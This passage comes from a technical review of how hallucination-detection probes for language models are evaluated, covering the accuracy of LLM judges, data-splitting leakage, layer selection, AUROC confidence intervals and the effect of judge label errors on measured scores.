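Obeso and colleagues checked a judge, Claude Sonnet 4 with web search, on long answers, which are the hardest to label. They started from LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that ask for facts, and wrote about ten times as many new prompts, including questions about court cases and requests for citations. Most prompts asked the model for as many names, dates and numbers as possible. The judge had to copy out each entity word for word and check that it was correct in context, so a real journal cited for an article it never published counted as wrong.

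The judge occasionally hallucinated too. For example, it might report an error in a sentence about an investment in Facebook when the answer contained no such sentence. The researchers therefore discarded every annotation whose text did not appear verbatim in the answer. This removes entities the judge invented but cannot correct wrong labels on entities that do appear in the answer.

An annotator searched the web for evidence on 50 randomly drawn entities without seeing the judge's labels, and agreed with the judge on 42 of them (84%). The 95% Wilson interval is 71% to 92%, so the two might disagree on between 8% and 29% of entities. The researchers don't report which label the judge gave when the two disagreed, so its sensitivity and false-positive rate are unknown. The 50 entities came from the judge's list, so the check could not reveal hallucinations that the judge had failed to list.

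To measure such omissions, the researchers built answers with known errors. A language model reworded Wikipedia passages as conversation, and a model inserted 904 errors, such as wrong dates and misattributed quotes, into 100 of these texts. The judge found 729 of the errors, a sensitivity of 80.6%. It also flagged 15.8% of the entities it had extracted from unaltered text.

The judge gave the right label to all 729 inserted errors that overlapped an entity it listed. It missed the other 175 because it never listed them. The AUROC covers only listed entities, so these missed errors are absent from the test set rather than mislabeled in it. Training treats their tokens as background text, with a target of 0 and a tenth of the weight of listed entities. The judge's false flags do more damage to the evaluation, because they put supported entities among the positives.

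The researchers point out that facts from Wikipedia are probably easier to verify than what a model writes unprompted, so real hallucinations may be harder to catch and the measured rates may be too favourable.

### The probe trained on those labels

The probe gives an entity the highest score among its tokens because an average would dilute the signal: in "born in 2002", only the last digits may be wrong. Training follows the same idea. With BCE standing for the logistic-regression penalty, y for the label and p for the score, the loss is

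(1 − ω) × Σ over tokens of w × BCE(y, p) + ω × Σ over entities of BCE(y, highest p in the entity).

The weight w is 10 for tokens inside a listed entity and 1 elsewhere. The researchers raise ω from 0 to 1 during training, so every token provides a training signal at the start, but only the highest-scoring token in each entity matters by the end. For a supported entity, training on the highest-scoring token forces all the entity's tokens to score low.

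The version with adapters uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds small trainable matrices to the layers below the probe and so also changes the hidden states. The table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B. Recall is the share of hallucinated entities that the probe flags at the cut-off where it also wrongly flags 10% of supported entities, with the judge's labels taken as correct.

| Test set | Linear probe: AUROC | Linear probe: recall | LoRA probe: AUROC | LoRA probe: recall |
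|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.867 | 65% | 0.905 | 72% |
| HealthBench (medical, not in training) | 0.873 | 65% | 0.906 | 71% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.948 | 86% | 0.983 | 95% |
| MATH (mathematics, not in training) | 0.864 | 69% | 0.875 | 65% |

Even with an AUROC of 0.9, the better probe misses more than a quarter of the hallucinated entities in long answers at this cut-off. Obeso and colleagues consider this insufficient for production use. On MATH, the LoRA probe has the higher AUROC but the lower recall, which is possible because AUROC averages over all cut-offs, while recall here depends on one.

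The TriviaQA scores come from an easier test, because the researchers sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time. A judge with reference answers supplied these labels, and another judge marked the final answers in MATH, so the audit of the entity labels doesn't cover the labels for either dataset.

LoRA can also make the model's responses worse, which the AUROC doesn't measure. With the default settings, a GPT-4.1 judge preferred the adapted Llama-3.1-8B to the original in only 34.4% of comparisons. Adding a strong penalty for changing the model's next-token probabilities raised that to 52.8% and lowered the LongFact AUROC by 0.004.

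One experiment tests the probe without relying on Claude's entity labels. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with known answers, the system declined to answer whenever the probe scored a token above 0.5. Llama-3.3-70B then attempted 19.1% of the questions instead of 76.1%, and its accuracy on attempted questions rose from 27.9% to 50.4%. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 55% to 9%, and right answers fell from 21% to 10%. The probe therefore detects wrong answers, not just Claude's labelling habits, though declining to answer at this threshold also loses more than half of the right answers.

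### A check on a different task

Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, also tested detectors on LongFact, but with a different judge, GPT-5 mini. Their detector computes a set of features from each token's hidden state, keeps the highest value of each feature across the answer, and classifies the result. It reached AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.86 on long answers. On short questions, the judge compared each answer with a reference, but LongFact has no reference answers and the judge had no search tool, so it labelled the LongFact answers from memory.

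The researchers could not hand-label enough of their own answers, so they checked the judge, GPT-5 mini, on TruthfulQA, which comes with human labels. The judge flagged 869 of 873 incorrect answers (99.5% sensitivity) and 83 of 980 correct ones (an 8.5% false-positive rate). Its labels matched the human labels for 95.3% of answers, and the counts give a kappa of 0.91.

These 1,853 answers remained after the researchers filtered an initial set of 2,000. The judge re-evaluated each answer it had flagged, using only its own knowledge, and the researchers dropped the answer if its verdict changed. This removed 147 answers. If people had marked all 147 correct, the judge's first verdicts would have had 88.3% agreement with the human labels and a false-positive rate of 20.4%. If people had marked them all incorrect, agreement would have been 95.7%. The published agreement figure is therefore close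 to the best case for the first verdicts.

The larger problem is that the validation used the protocol with references. Fujikawa and Sato state that the 95.3% does not establish the accuracy of the LongFact labels. Based on their counts, the judge's false-positive rate on LongFact must have been lower than the 8.5% found in the validation. A judge that wrongly flags 8.5% of correct answers and flags nearly all incorrect ones would flag at least 8.5% of any large collection, but GPT-5 mini flagged only 156 (4.5%) of the 3,440 LongFact answers by Llama-3.3-70B with a limit of 1,024 tokens. Its sensitivity may have been lower too.

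The judge may also have missed more errors in longer answers. When the researchers raised the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens, the 70B model's answers became about four times as long, yet the share of the test set that the judge flagged fell from 13.2% to 5.1%. For Mistral-Nemo, it fell from 20.0% to 10.2%. One label covers the whole answer, so longer answers should be more likely to be flagged. But the prompts also differed, and the models may equally have written more cautiously. Human labels on a sample of these answers would help to decide between the two explanations.

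### Why error rates change with the task

A judge's accuracy depends on the evidence it has, the length of the answer and the kind of error. A capable model's training data probably contains many refutations of the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. LongFact answers contain many obscure names and dates, and the model may have memorized nothing about them.

Obeso and colleagues measured a similar drop when they asked Llama models whether their own answers contained hallucinations. The AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.89 on trivia but only 0.58 to 0.68 on sentences from long answers. Fine-tuning the models for this task barely helped. GPT-5 mini is a stronger model, so its drop could be quite different in size, but good results on short answers are not enough to show that a judge is reliable on long ones.

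A judge's accuracy can vary with what it has to label, even on the same answers. *Refusing the Impossible* used a newer judge, Claude Opus 4.6, to label responses to coding requests that no program can satisfy. The judge matched people on 94% of outcomes (hallucination, refusal or correct). Agreement was 67% when it also had to name the type of behaviour, such as whether a model fabricated code confidently or hedged first. It agreed with people about where in the code the hallucination appeared for 29 of 30 responses.

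If refusals count as not hallucinated, the outcome labels have a sensitivity of 93% (42 of 45) and a false-positive rate of 5% (5 of 93). The interval for sensitivity is still wide (82% to 98%). The judge also received a note explaining why each request was impossible, which makes its task much easier than checking a biography. These rates would be a poor estimate for Opus 4.6 on medical answers.

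Most of the disagreements involved solvable requests where the model used a real package but invented part of its interface. At least some of these must be among the five responses that people accepted and the judge flagged. An invented method fits the paper's definition of a hallucination, so in those cases the human label may be wrong.

A random audit can also miss a rare failure. The researchers found that their judge often labelled an empty response a refusal, apparently because the accompanying note said the task was impossible. They fixed this with a rule that affected 33 of 6,137 responses. A random sample of 138 would contain fewer than one such response on average, so it also helps to read unusual outputs.

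Measuring agreement separately for each type of question also matters within a benchmark. In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) trained probes for models that answer questions about images, using labels from a judge that saw the correct answers. About two thirds of their 10,000 questions were yes-or-no questions. A single agreement rate would mostly measure how well the judge grades yes-or-no answers, and could hide poor labels on the open-ended questions.

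### When the judge labels its own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text written by the same model or a closely related one. In a hallucination audit, it would appear as lower sensitivity on those models' answers. Possible causes include familiar style and shared knowledge. For example, a model that writes a wrong date because it learned it that way will probably accept the date when checking from memory. Web search should reduce the effect of shared knowledge, but only for claims the judge chooses to look up.

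To measure self-preference, the evaluator has to compare the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate across generators, using human labels for each. Comparing how often the judge flags each generator is not enough, because one generator may make fewer mistakes. Valjakka and colleagues' counts show that, with the factual-correctness prompt, Llama-3-8B missed 63% of its own hallucinated answers and 76% of Mistral's. It missed most hallucinated answers from both generators, and a slightly smaller share of its own, so its high miss rate on its own answers is not evidence of self-preference.

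The other audits can't be used to measure how strong the effect is in newer judges. Obeso and colleagues used Claude to label answers by Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models, Fujikawa and Sato used GPT-5 mini on Llama and Mistral, and none of the 17 generators in *Refusing the Impossible* was a Claude model. Choosing a judge from another developer is a sensible precaution. It matters most when the alternative is to use the model whose hidden states the probe reads, since the judge and the probe may then make the same mistakes.

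### When the judge changes

Developers update and retire models, so a team that tests its probe every few months may end up with labels from different judges. Obeso and colleagues tested one such change by relabelling 224 answers with Claude Opus 4. AUROC rose from 0.910 to 0.923 for the Llama-3.1-8B probe and from 0.933 to 0.941 for the 70B probe.

They conclude that the labels are robust to the choice of judge. A shift of about 0.01 in AUROC doesn't undermine the claim that these probes work, but it matters when comparing probes, because linear probes and small neural networks often differ by no more than that. Ranking two probes therefore requires labels from the same judge on the same answers.

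The researchers trained the probes on labels from Sonnet 4, so probes that had learned that model's peculiar mistakes should do worse on labels from Opus 4. Both probes did slightly better, which is weak evidence that they had not learned those mistakes. But the two judges come from the same developer and used the same method, so the test cannot detect mistakes they share.

A newer judge model can match human labels less closely than an older one. With the faithfulness prompt used by Valjakka and colleagues, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged more of Llama-3-8B's correct answers than the smaller and earlier GPT-5-mini did. If the judge uses web search, new pages can also change its verdicts even when the model stays the same. An evaluator should therefore record the exact model version, the prompt, the date and the evidence behind each label. After any change, the evaluator can run the new judge on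 the old audit sample, which takes little work, and compare the resulting confusion matrix with the previous one.

### When two judges agree

Teams without human labels sometimes run a second judge and report how often the two agree. On a yes-or-no label, exactly one judge is wrong when they disagree, and both are right or both are wrong when they agree. So

error rate of judge A + error rate of judge B = share of disagreements + 2 × share of answers on which both are wrong.

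Comparing the judges shows only how often they disagree. If they disagree on 4% of answers, each could have an error rate of 2%. If they are also both wrong on another 20%, each could have an error rate of 22%. The disagreement rate therefore proves that there are errors without putting an upper limit on them. Judges that learned from similar text or read the same search results are likely to be wrong together more often than chance would predict.

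The double check by Fujikawa and Sato, for example, uses one model in both roles. On SQuAD, where the first pass had reference answers and the second used only the model's knowledge, the filter discarded 18% to 25% of answers. On LongFact, where both passes used only the model's knowledge, it discarded 1.4% to 6.6%. The two passes disagreed less often on LongFact even though the judge had less evidence there, which the researchers attribute to the shared knowledge.

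Part of that gap comes from the number of flags, since the judge rechecked only flagged answers. Among the training answers by Llama-3.1-8B, it reversed 5% of flags on LongFact with the 256-token limit (44 of 908) and 25% on SQuAD (710 of 2,873), which supports this explanation. For Llama-3.3-70B, it reversed 32% on LongFact (66 of 204) and 41% on SQuAD (954 of 2,307). When reversals are this frequent, neither the judge's first labels nor its rechecks can be assumed reliable.

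The recheck also skips answers that the judge accepted the first time, so any it wrongly accepted stay in the test set as negatives. Human annotators would find these errors only if the audit sample included answers the judge had passed. A team with two judges likewise needs human annotators to check a random sample of the answers on which both judges agree.

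## Computing the AUROC without fooling oneself

An evaluator who has labels can compute the AUROC in one line of code. Before that, they must decide what counts as one item, how to split the data and which layer to use, and a poor decision can raise the AUROC by 0.1 or more.

### What gets a score

A probe applied to every token produces hundreds of scores for a long answer, while the judge may have given one label to the whole answer or one to each entity. The evaluator has to choose which unit counts as one positive or negative example and how to combine the token scores within it.

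Treating every token as a separate example can inflate the AUROC. Most tokens belong to words such as "the" and "and", which a probe easily learns to score low. Suppose a probe always ranks hallucinated tokens above these easy tokens, but ranks them above the tokens of correct names and dates only 70% of the time. If the easy tokens make up 90% of the negatives and the names and dates make up the rest, the AUROC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.97.

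Scoring by token also gives long hallucinations more weight. An invented sentence of 30 tokens adds 30 positives, while a wrong year adds one or two. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) therefore scores whole spans, with partial credit for overlap because its annotators often disagreed about the exact boundaries.

For larger units, the usual rules are the maximum and the mean of the token scores. The mean dilutes a short error, as in the "born in 2002" example. If one token of a 50-token answer scores 0.9 and the rest score 0.1, the mean is 0.116, so the answer ranks below a correct one whose tokens all score 0.15. The maximum tends to rise with length, even when every token is supported. If each supported token has an independent 1% chance of scoring above 0.5, then 18% of supported 20-token answers contain such a token, and 87% of supported 200-token answers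 do.

The unit being scored can change within a single results table. Obeso and colleagues scored every listed entity in long answers, only the entity that answers the question in TriviaQA, and the whole solution in MATH, using its highest token score. Their AUROCs on the three sets measure performance on different tasks. An evaluator should choose the unit that the finished system will flag, so a tool that puts one warning on each answer needs an answer-level AUROC.

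### Keeping related answers together

If a model answers the same question ten times, its answers are often mostly right or mostly wrong. A probe trained on nine of them can predict the label of the tenth by recognising the question.

Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, measured how much this helps. They generated ten answers per question, labelled them by similarity to reference answers, and put 75% of the answers in the training set. They first assigned each answer separately, so the chance that a question had answers on both sides of the split was 1 − 0.75¹⁰ − 0.25¹⁰, or about 94%. They then assigned whole questions to one side, keeping the answers, labels and training procedure the same. The table gives AUROCs on answers by Qwen2.5-7B for two trained detectors, HARP and the researchers' own LOTUS.

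| Dataset | HARP, split by answer | HARP, split by question | LOTUS, split by answer | LOTUS, split by question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.810 | 0.677 | 0.911 | 0.793 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.852 | 0.775 | 0.940 | 0.878 |
| TriviaQA | 0.925 | 0.888 | 0.941 | 0.917 |
| TyDiQA-GP | 0.918 | 0.799 | 0.947 | 0.879 |

LOTUS has a higher AUROC than HARP under either split. But HARP's released code splits by answer, and under that split HARP scores 0.810 on NQ-Open, while LOTUS scores 0.793 under the stricter split. A reader who compared these two numbers from separate papers would wrongly conclude that HARP is better.

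Leakage can also push a score down. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), the data came in pairs of near-identical items with opposite labels. When a random split put one item of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set, the probe tended to give the test item the training item's label. Accuracy at layer 8 was 24%, far below chance, but 56% when pairs were kept together. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* also uses a true and a false answer to each prompt. It describes a split balanced by class but doesn't mention grouping by prompt, so its AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00 may be too high or too low.

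Shared documents cause a milder version of the problem. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) covers 1,138 financial questions about 278 documents, and a split that ignored the documents inflated AUROC by up to 0.03. For retrieval-augmented answers, the evaluator has to put all answers to a question on the same side of the split, even if different generators wrote them. Questions that share a passage also have to stay together, so a question that uses passages A and B belongs on the same side as one that uses B and C.

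Every later step has to use the same grouping. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) also kept questions apart when calibrating scores and choosing thresholds.

### Choosing the layer before seeing the test scores

If an evaluator scores linear probes from all 32 layers of a model on the test set and reports only the best, the reported AUROC will be too high on average. Suppose every probe has a true AUROC of 0.80, and each measured value has a standard deviation of about 0.04 from test-set sampling. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 32 values would average about 0.88. Probes on neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the real inflation is smaller.

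Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured the effect on models of electrical brain recordings. They computed

selection penalty = highest test score of any layer − test score of the layer chosen on validation data.

Over 36 comparisons, the penalty averaged 0.034 and reached 0.191. In nine of them, choosing the layer on the test set changed whether an inner layer was better than the output layer. The penalty probably overstates the inflation a little, because using a small validation set can also lead to choosing a worse layer.

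The choice of layer may matter less for hidden states of language models. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable* reports the best layer for each model and dataset, and estimates that using one fixed layer per model would lower the AUROC by at most 0.02, which is still enough to change the ranking of methods with similar scores.

An evaluator can avoid this by using three separate sets of answers. They train on the first, compare layers, token positions and penalties on a validation set, and score the best combination once on the test set. Mrykhin and Malykh set aside 1,000 questions per dataset for validation. With fewer labels, an evaluator can use five-fold cross-validation, which divides the training data into five parts, trains on four, scores the fifth, and repeats until every part has been scored. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chose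 the layer this way and kept paired examples in the same part.

The winning probe's validation score is not a fair estimate either, because the probe won partly by luck on those answers. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), which reports a correlation instead of an AUROC, the test value was lower than the validation value for nine of 12 models.

Choosing a probe's settings by AUROC also requires a rule for ties. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), with 100 examples per class, every strength of penalty on the probe's weights gave a cross-validated AUROC of about 1. Software that takes the first maximum would have picked the heaviest penalty, which reduces the probe to the difference between the average hidden states of the two classes. The researchers broke ties by choosing the penalty with the lowest logistic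 loss on held-out data, because the loss still varies when the AUROC doesn't.

The validation answers should also be ones the evaluator would have before deployment. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on textbook-style medical text and tested them on other styles. The average gap between styles was 0.095 when the researchers picked the best layer for each style, and 0.160 when they picked the layer using textbook text alone. The second figure is the relevant one for a team that can't know in advance how its users will write.

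### How wide the interval is

For each hallucinated answer, one can compute the share of supported answers that score lower, with ties counting one half. The AUROC is the average of these shares, so with 40 hallucinated answers it is an average of only 40 numbers. Let n₁ be the number of hallucinated answers and s₁ the standard deviation of their shares. For each of the n₀ supported answers, take the share of hallucinated answers that score higher, and call the standard deviation of those shares s₀. DeLong and colleagues showed in 1988 that

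standard error = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀).

Hanley and McNeil's 1982 approximation gives s₁ ≈ 0.27 and s₀ ≈ 0.16 at an AUROC of 0.80. The 95% interval is the AUROC plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

| Hallucinated answers | Supported answers | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 360 | 0.043 | 0.72 to 0.88 |
| 40 | 3,600 | 0.042 | 0.72 to 0.88 |
| 400 | 360 | 0.016 | 0.77 to 0.83 |

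Adding 3,240 supported answers barely reduces the uncertainty in the AUROC, because nearly all of it comes from having only 40 hallucinated answers. A team whose generator seldom hallucinates therefore needs a much larger sample to include enough hallucinated answers for a precise estimate.

The formula assumes that the answers are independent. The bootstrap can drop this assumption by resampling whole questions:

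1. Keep the trained probe and its test scores fixed.
2. Draw questions at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the test set. A question drawn twice brings in all its answers twice.
3. Compute the AUROC of the drawn answers.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times and discard the 50 lowest and 50 highest results. The remaining range is the 95% interval.

Step 2 draws questions because resampling single answers can make the interval too narrow. If a test set has 100 questions with ten answers each, and all ten answers to a question have the same label and score, it contains 1,000 answers but only 100 independent results. Resampling single answers would then make the interval about a third of its proper width.

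When positives are scarce, a resampled set may contain none, which leaves the AUROC undefined. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) discards such sets. If each question has only one answer, the evaluator can instead resample the hallucinated and supported answers separately, as *Auditing the Judge* (2026) does, to keep both counts fixed.

Because the probe stays fixed, the interval doesn't include how much the AUROC would change after retraining. *Auditing the Judge* reports this variation separately, with standard deviations of 0.003 to 0.014 across random starting points. Logistic regression with a penalty on its weights has a single best solution, so the starting point hardly matters, but a different training sample would still change that solution. The interval is also computed as if every label were correct, so it doesn't account for the judge's mistakes.

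### Comparing two probes

Two probes tested on the same answers tend to make mistakes on the same ones, so their AUROCs rise and fall together across bootstrap draws. Their separate intervals can overlap even when one probe is reliably better. In a paired bootstrap, the evaluator computes both AUROCs on every draw and records the difference between them. If the 95% interval for that difference excludes zero, the difference is unlikely to be due to luck in the choice of test questions.

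Mrykhin and Malykh used this test to compare their probe with a linear one. On TriviaQA, with 17,944 test questions answered by Qwen3-8B, the gain was 0.094, with an interval of 0.088 to 0.100. On MedQA, with answers by Qwen3-0.6B, the gain was 0.005, with an interval of −0.037 to 0.048, so they claimed no improvement. On the mathematics set GSM8K, all models answered the same 1,319 questions, yet the interval was 0.037 wide for the smallest model and 0.134 wide for the largest, probably because the largest model made fewer mistakes and so left fewer positives.

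The DeLong test gives a similar result without resampling. It subtracts each answer's share under one probe from its share under the other, then puts the standard deviations of these differences, calculated separately for hallucinated and supported answers, into the formula above. Dividing the difference in AUROC by the resulting standard error gives z, and a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

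Suppose the differences for hallucinated answers have a standard deviation of 0.10, and there are enough supported answers that their sampling error is negligible. With 40 positives, the standard error is 0.016, which is larger than a gap of 0.01. A gap that size would need about 385 positives to be significant at the 5% level.

*Pinocchio* (2026) reports both DeLong tests and bootstrap intervals. Its detector's AUROC was 0.214 higher than the best baseline's on 1,953 examples, so either method alone would have been enough to establish the difference. For smaller gaps, the choice matters if the data include several answers to the same question, because the standard DeLong test treats all answers as independent.

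Testing many pairs of measures produces some significant differences by chance. *The First Token Knows* (2026) compared a confidence measure with three baselines on six pairings of model and dataset. Of these 18 tests, 13 were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one. The measure is therefore better overall, but a single result with a p-value of 0.025 is weak evidence about the model and dataset it came from.

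### When pooling hides the answer

Test sets often combine answers from several generators. Suppose generator A wrote 100 answers, of which 10 are hallucinated, and generator B wrote 100, of which 50 are. A useless probe recognises only who wrote the answer, and scores all of A's answers 0.2 and all of B's 0.6. Within each generator every pair is a tie, so both AUROCs are 0.5. The pooled set has 60 × 140 = 8,400 pairs:

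| Hallucinated answer from | Supported answer from | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 10 × 90 = 900 | 450 (ties) |
| B | B | 50 × 50 = 2,500 | 1,250 (ties) |
| B | A | 50 × 90 = 4,500 | 4,500 (all right) |
| A | B | 10 × 50 = 500 | 0 (all wrong) |

The pooled AUROC is 6,200 / 8,400, or 0.74. More than half of the pairs combine a hallucinated answer from B with a supported one from A, and the probe ranks all of these correctly without detecting any hallucinations. It would not help an operator who runs only generator B.

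Pooling can also make a good probe look bad. If a probe ranks every pair correctly within each generator but scores all of A's answers above all of B's, it ranks 900 + 2,500 + 0 + 500 = 3,900 pairs correctly overall, and its pooled AUROC is 0.46.

Cross-validation can have a similar effect, because each fold has its own detector and the detectors' scores may not share a scale. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), a detector called Gated Hybrid had the highest AUROC on long answers, 0.731, when the researchers averaged the AUROCs of five folds. When they pooled the scores before computing the AUROC, Gated Hybrid dropped to 0.688, behind a rival at 0.728.

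Sharma and colleagues also treated each question as a group, computing AUROC from pairs of answers to the same question. For HARP on Qwen's TruthfulQA answers, this within-question AUROC was 0.678, compared with a pooled AUROC of 0.775, so some of HARP's success came from spotting questions that the model tends to get wrong. Spotting such questions helps in deciding when to warn a user, but not in choosing between two answers to the same question. On TyDiQA-GP, the within-question AUROC was higher than the pooled one (0.827 compared with 0.799).

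An evaluator should therefore report the AUROC for each generator and each task, along with their plain average and the number of positives used to compute each value. Generator A's AUROC, for example, would be computed from only ten hallucinated answers, so its interval would be roughly ±0.17 even for a good probe. The pooling gaps measured on RAGTruth appear later, with the other results on retrieval-augmented answers.

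### Precision-recall area and recall at a fixed false-positive rate

Two probes with the same AUROC can suit different jobs. Suppose probe A scores 60% of hallucinated answers higher than every supported answer, and scatters the other 40% at random among the supported ones. Its AUROC is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80. Probe B scores 60% of supported answers lower than every hallucinated answer, and scatters the other 40% at random among the hallucinated ones. Its AUROC is also 0.80. The table gives points on the two ROC curves.

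| Supported answers wrongly flagged | Probe A: hallucinations caught | Probe B: hallucinations caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60.4% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 64% | 25% |
| 20% | 68% | 50% |
| 40% | 76% | 100% |

Probe A is far better for blocking answers automatically, where false alarms do a lot of harm, but Probe B is better for deciding which answers can skip human review, since it clears 60% of the supported answers without clearing any hallucinations.

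Smaller differences of this kind occur in real results. On long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, Obeso and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.706 for perplexity and 0.714 for semantic entropy. With 10% of supported entities wrongly flagged, perplexity caught 30% of the hallucinated ones and semantic entropy caught 39%.

The other metric often reported with AUROC is the area under the precision-recall curve. The curve plots precision, the share of flags that are right, against recall as the cut-off falls. A standard way to compute the area is to go down the ranking from the highest score and average the precision at each hallucinated answer. In the seven-answer example used earlier, the order is hallucinated, supported, hallucinated, hallucinated, then three supported. The precisions at the hallucinated answers are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/4, so the area is 0.81.

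If each supported answer appears ten times, the AUROC stays at 0.83, but the precisions become 1/1, 2/12 and 3/13, and the area under the precision-recall curve falls to 0.47. Random scores give an area close to the prevalence, here 3/43, or 0.07. An evaluator has to report the prevalence beside the area, because an area of 0.47 could be excellent or poor depending on the prevalence. The precision operators see also depends on the prevalence after deployment.

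This sensitivity is useful when positives are rare, as they are among tokens. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports both areas, computed over the tokens of incorrect answers only, so they measure how well a detector locates an error in an answer already known to contain one. The paper also compares its detector with critic models that only mark tokens as wrong or not. With such yes-or-no scores, the AUROC is (1 + recall − false-positive rate) / 2, so a critic that catches 80% of wrong tokens and flags 10% of correct ones gets 0.85. A critic that gave graded scores might get a higher AUROC.

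Estimating recall at a 1% false-positive rate requires many supported answers, because the highest-scoring 1% of them determine the cut-off. With 360 supported answers, only three or four determine it, and one wrong label among those can change the recall substantially. For a test set of that size, it is safer to report recall at a 10% false-positive rate.

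## How the judge's errors change the AUROC

A judge's wrong labels can lower or raise a probe's AUROC. If the errors are unrelated to the probe's scores, they move the AUROC towards 0.5, and a short formula gives the size of the drop. If the probe tends to give high scores to the same supported answers that the judge wrongly flags, the AUROC can rise.

### Errors unrelated to the probe's score

Let a be the share of the judge's positives that are really supported, and b the share of its negatives that are really hallucinated. Let A be the true AUROC, the one that correct labels would give. Assume that within each true class the judge's errors are independent of the probe's score. Then the supported answers the judge wrongly flags have the same distribution of scores as those it accepts, and the hallucinated answers it misses have the same distribution as those it catches.

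The judged AUROC is the chance that a random judge positive scores higher than a random judge negative, with ties counting one half. Such a pair can have four make-ups:

| The judge's positive is really | The judge's negative is really | Share of pairs | Chance that the positive scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| hallucinated | supported | (1 − a)(1 − b) | A |
| hallucinated | hallucinated | (1 − a)b | ½ |
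| supported | supported | a(1 − b) | ½ |
| supported | hallucinated | ab | 1 − A |

The chance is above ½ by A − ½ in the top row, equal to ½ in the middle rows, and below ½ by the same A − ½ in the bottom row. The average over all pairs is therefore ½ plus [(1 − a)(1 − b) − ab] × (A − ½), and the square bracket simplifies to 1 − a − b:

judged AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5).

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved an equivalent formula for any scoring function.

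An audit usually yields the judge's sensitivity s and false-positive rate f, which have to be converted using the prevalence π:

a = (1 − π)f / (πs + (1 − π)f);

b = π(1 − s) / (π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − f)).

The judge in the earlier example caught 80% of hallucinated answers and wrongly flagged 4% of supported ones. The table applies the formula to that judge at two prevalences.

| | 5% hallucinated | 50% hallucinated |
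|---|---|---|
| a | 38/78 = 0.49 | 20/420 = 0.05 |
| b | 10/922 = 0.01 | 100/580 = 0.17 |
| 1 − a − b | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Judged AUROC if the true AUROC is 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Judged AUROC if the true AUROC is 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.89 |

The judged AUROC depends on the prevalence of hallucinations, although the true AUROC does not. A team that tests one probe on two generators could get a judged AUROC of 0.81 on the generator that hallucinates more and 0.70 on the other. The team might then conclude that the probe transfers badly, even though the probe ranks both sets of answers equally well. The judged AUROC drops because the judge's false positives make up nearly half of its flags when real hallucinations are rare.

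### The highest score a perfect probe can get

Setting the true AUROC to 1 gives the ceiling on the judged AUROC under independent errors:

ceiling = 1 − (a + b)/2.

The counts that Valjakka and colleagues published for GPT-5.4 give an idea of realistic values for a and b. On the 300 answers by Llama-3-8B, a was 0.14 and b was 0.08 with the factual-correctness prompt, so a perfect probe would score 0.89. With the faithfulness prompt, a was 0.45 and b was 0.02, so the maximum falls to 0.76. If the judge and the people flag the same share of answers, or if the judge flags exactly half, 1 − a − b equals Cohen's kappa. The two annotators in that study had a kappa of 0.81, so even with human labels, a probe that agreed perfectly with one annotator would score about 0.90 against the other.

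If an AUROC is above the ceiling, one of the inputs is wrong or the errors are not independent. This seems to be the case for the entity labels by Obeso and colleagues. Their judge caught 80.6% of inserted errors and had a false-positive rate of 15.8%. At those rates, the ceiling is at most 0.825, when about 48% of entities are hallucinated, and it falls to 0.67 when 10% are. But on long answers, the linear probe scored 0.867 and the LoRA probe 0.905.

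However, the 80.6% figure overstates the conflict, because the judge missed only errors that it never listed, and the AUROC leaves those out. Its sensitivity on the entities it did list was 100%. The table compares the two calculations.

| Listed entities that are really hallucinated | Ceiling with sensitivity 80.6% | Ceiling with sensitivity 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 30% | 0.80 | 0.87 |
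| 50% | 0.82 | 0.93 |

At the more suitable sensitivity of 100%, the linear probe's score is possible if at least 30% of the listed entities are hallucinated, and the LoRA probe's score is possible if at least 40% are. If the true share is lower, the scores could still arise because the judge wrongly flags fewer entities in natural answers than in reworded Wikipedia passages, or because the probe shares some of the judge's errors. We can't tell from these numbers which explanation is right.

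The human check of 50 entities also can't show how close either probe is to the AUROC ceiling. When the judge flags half of the items, the ceiling equals the judge's rate of agreement with people. That rate was 84%, with an interval of 71% to 92%, so the ceiling could lie between 0.71 and 0.92. Both probes' scores fall within that range.

### Rankings survive, but gaps shrink

Menon and colleagues concluded from their formula that the judged AUROC rises with the true AUROC as long as a + b is below 1, so the probe with the highest AUROC on the judge's labels also has the highest on the correct ones. An evaluator who only wants to pick the better of two probes does not need to know a or b, provided that the judge's errors are independent of both probes' scores.

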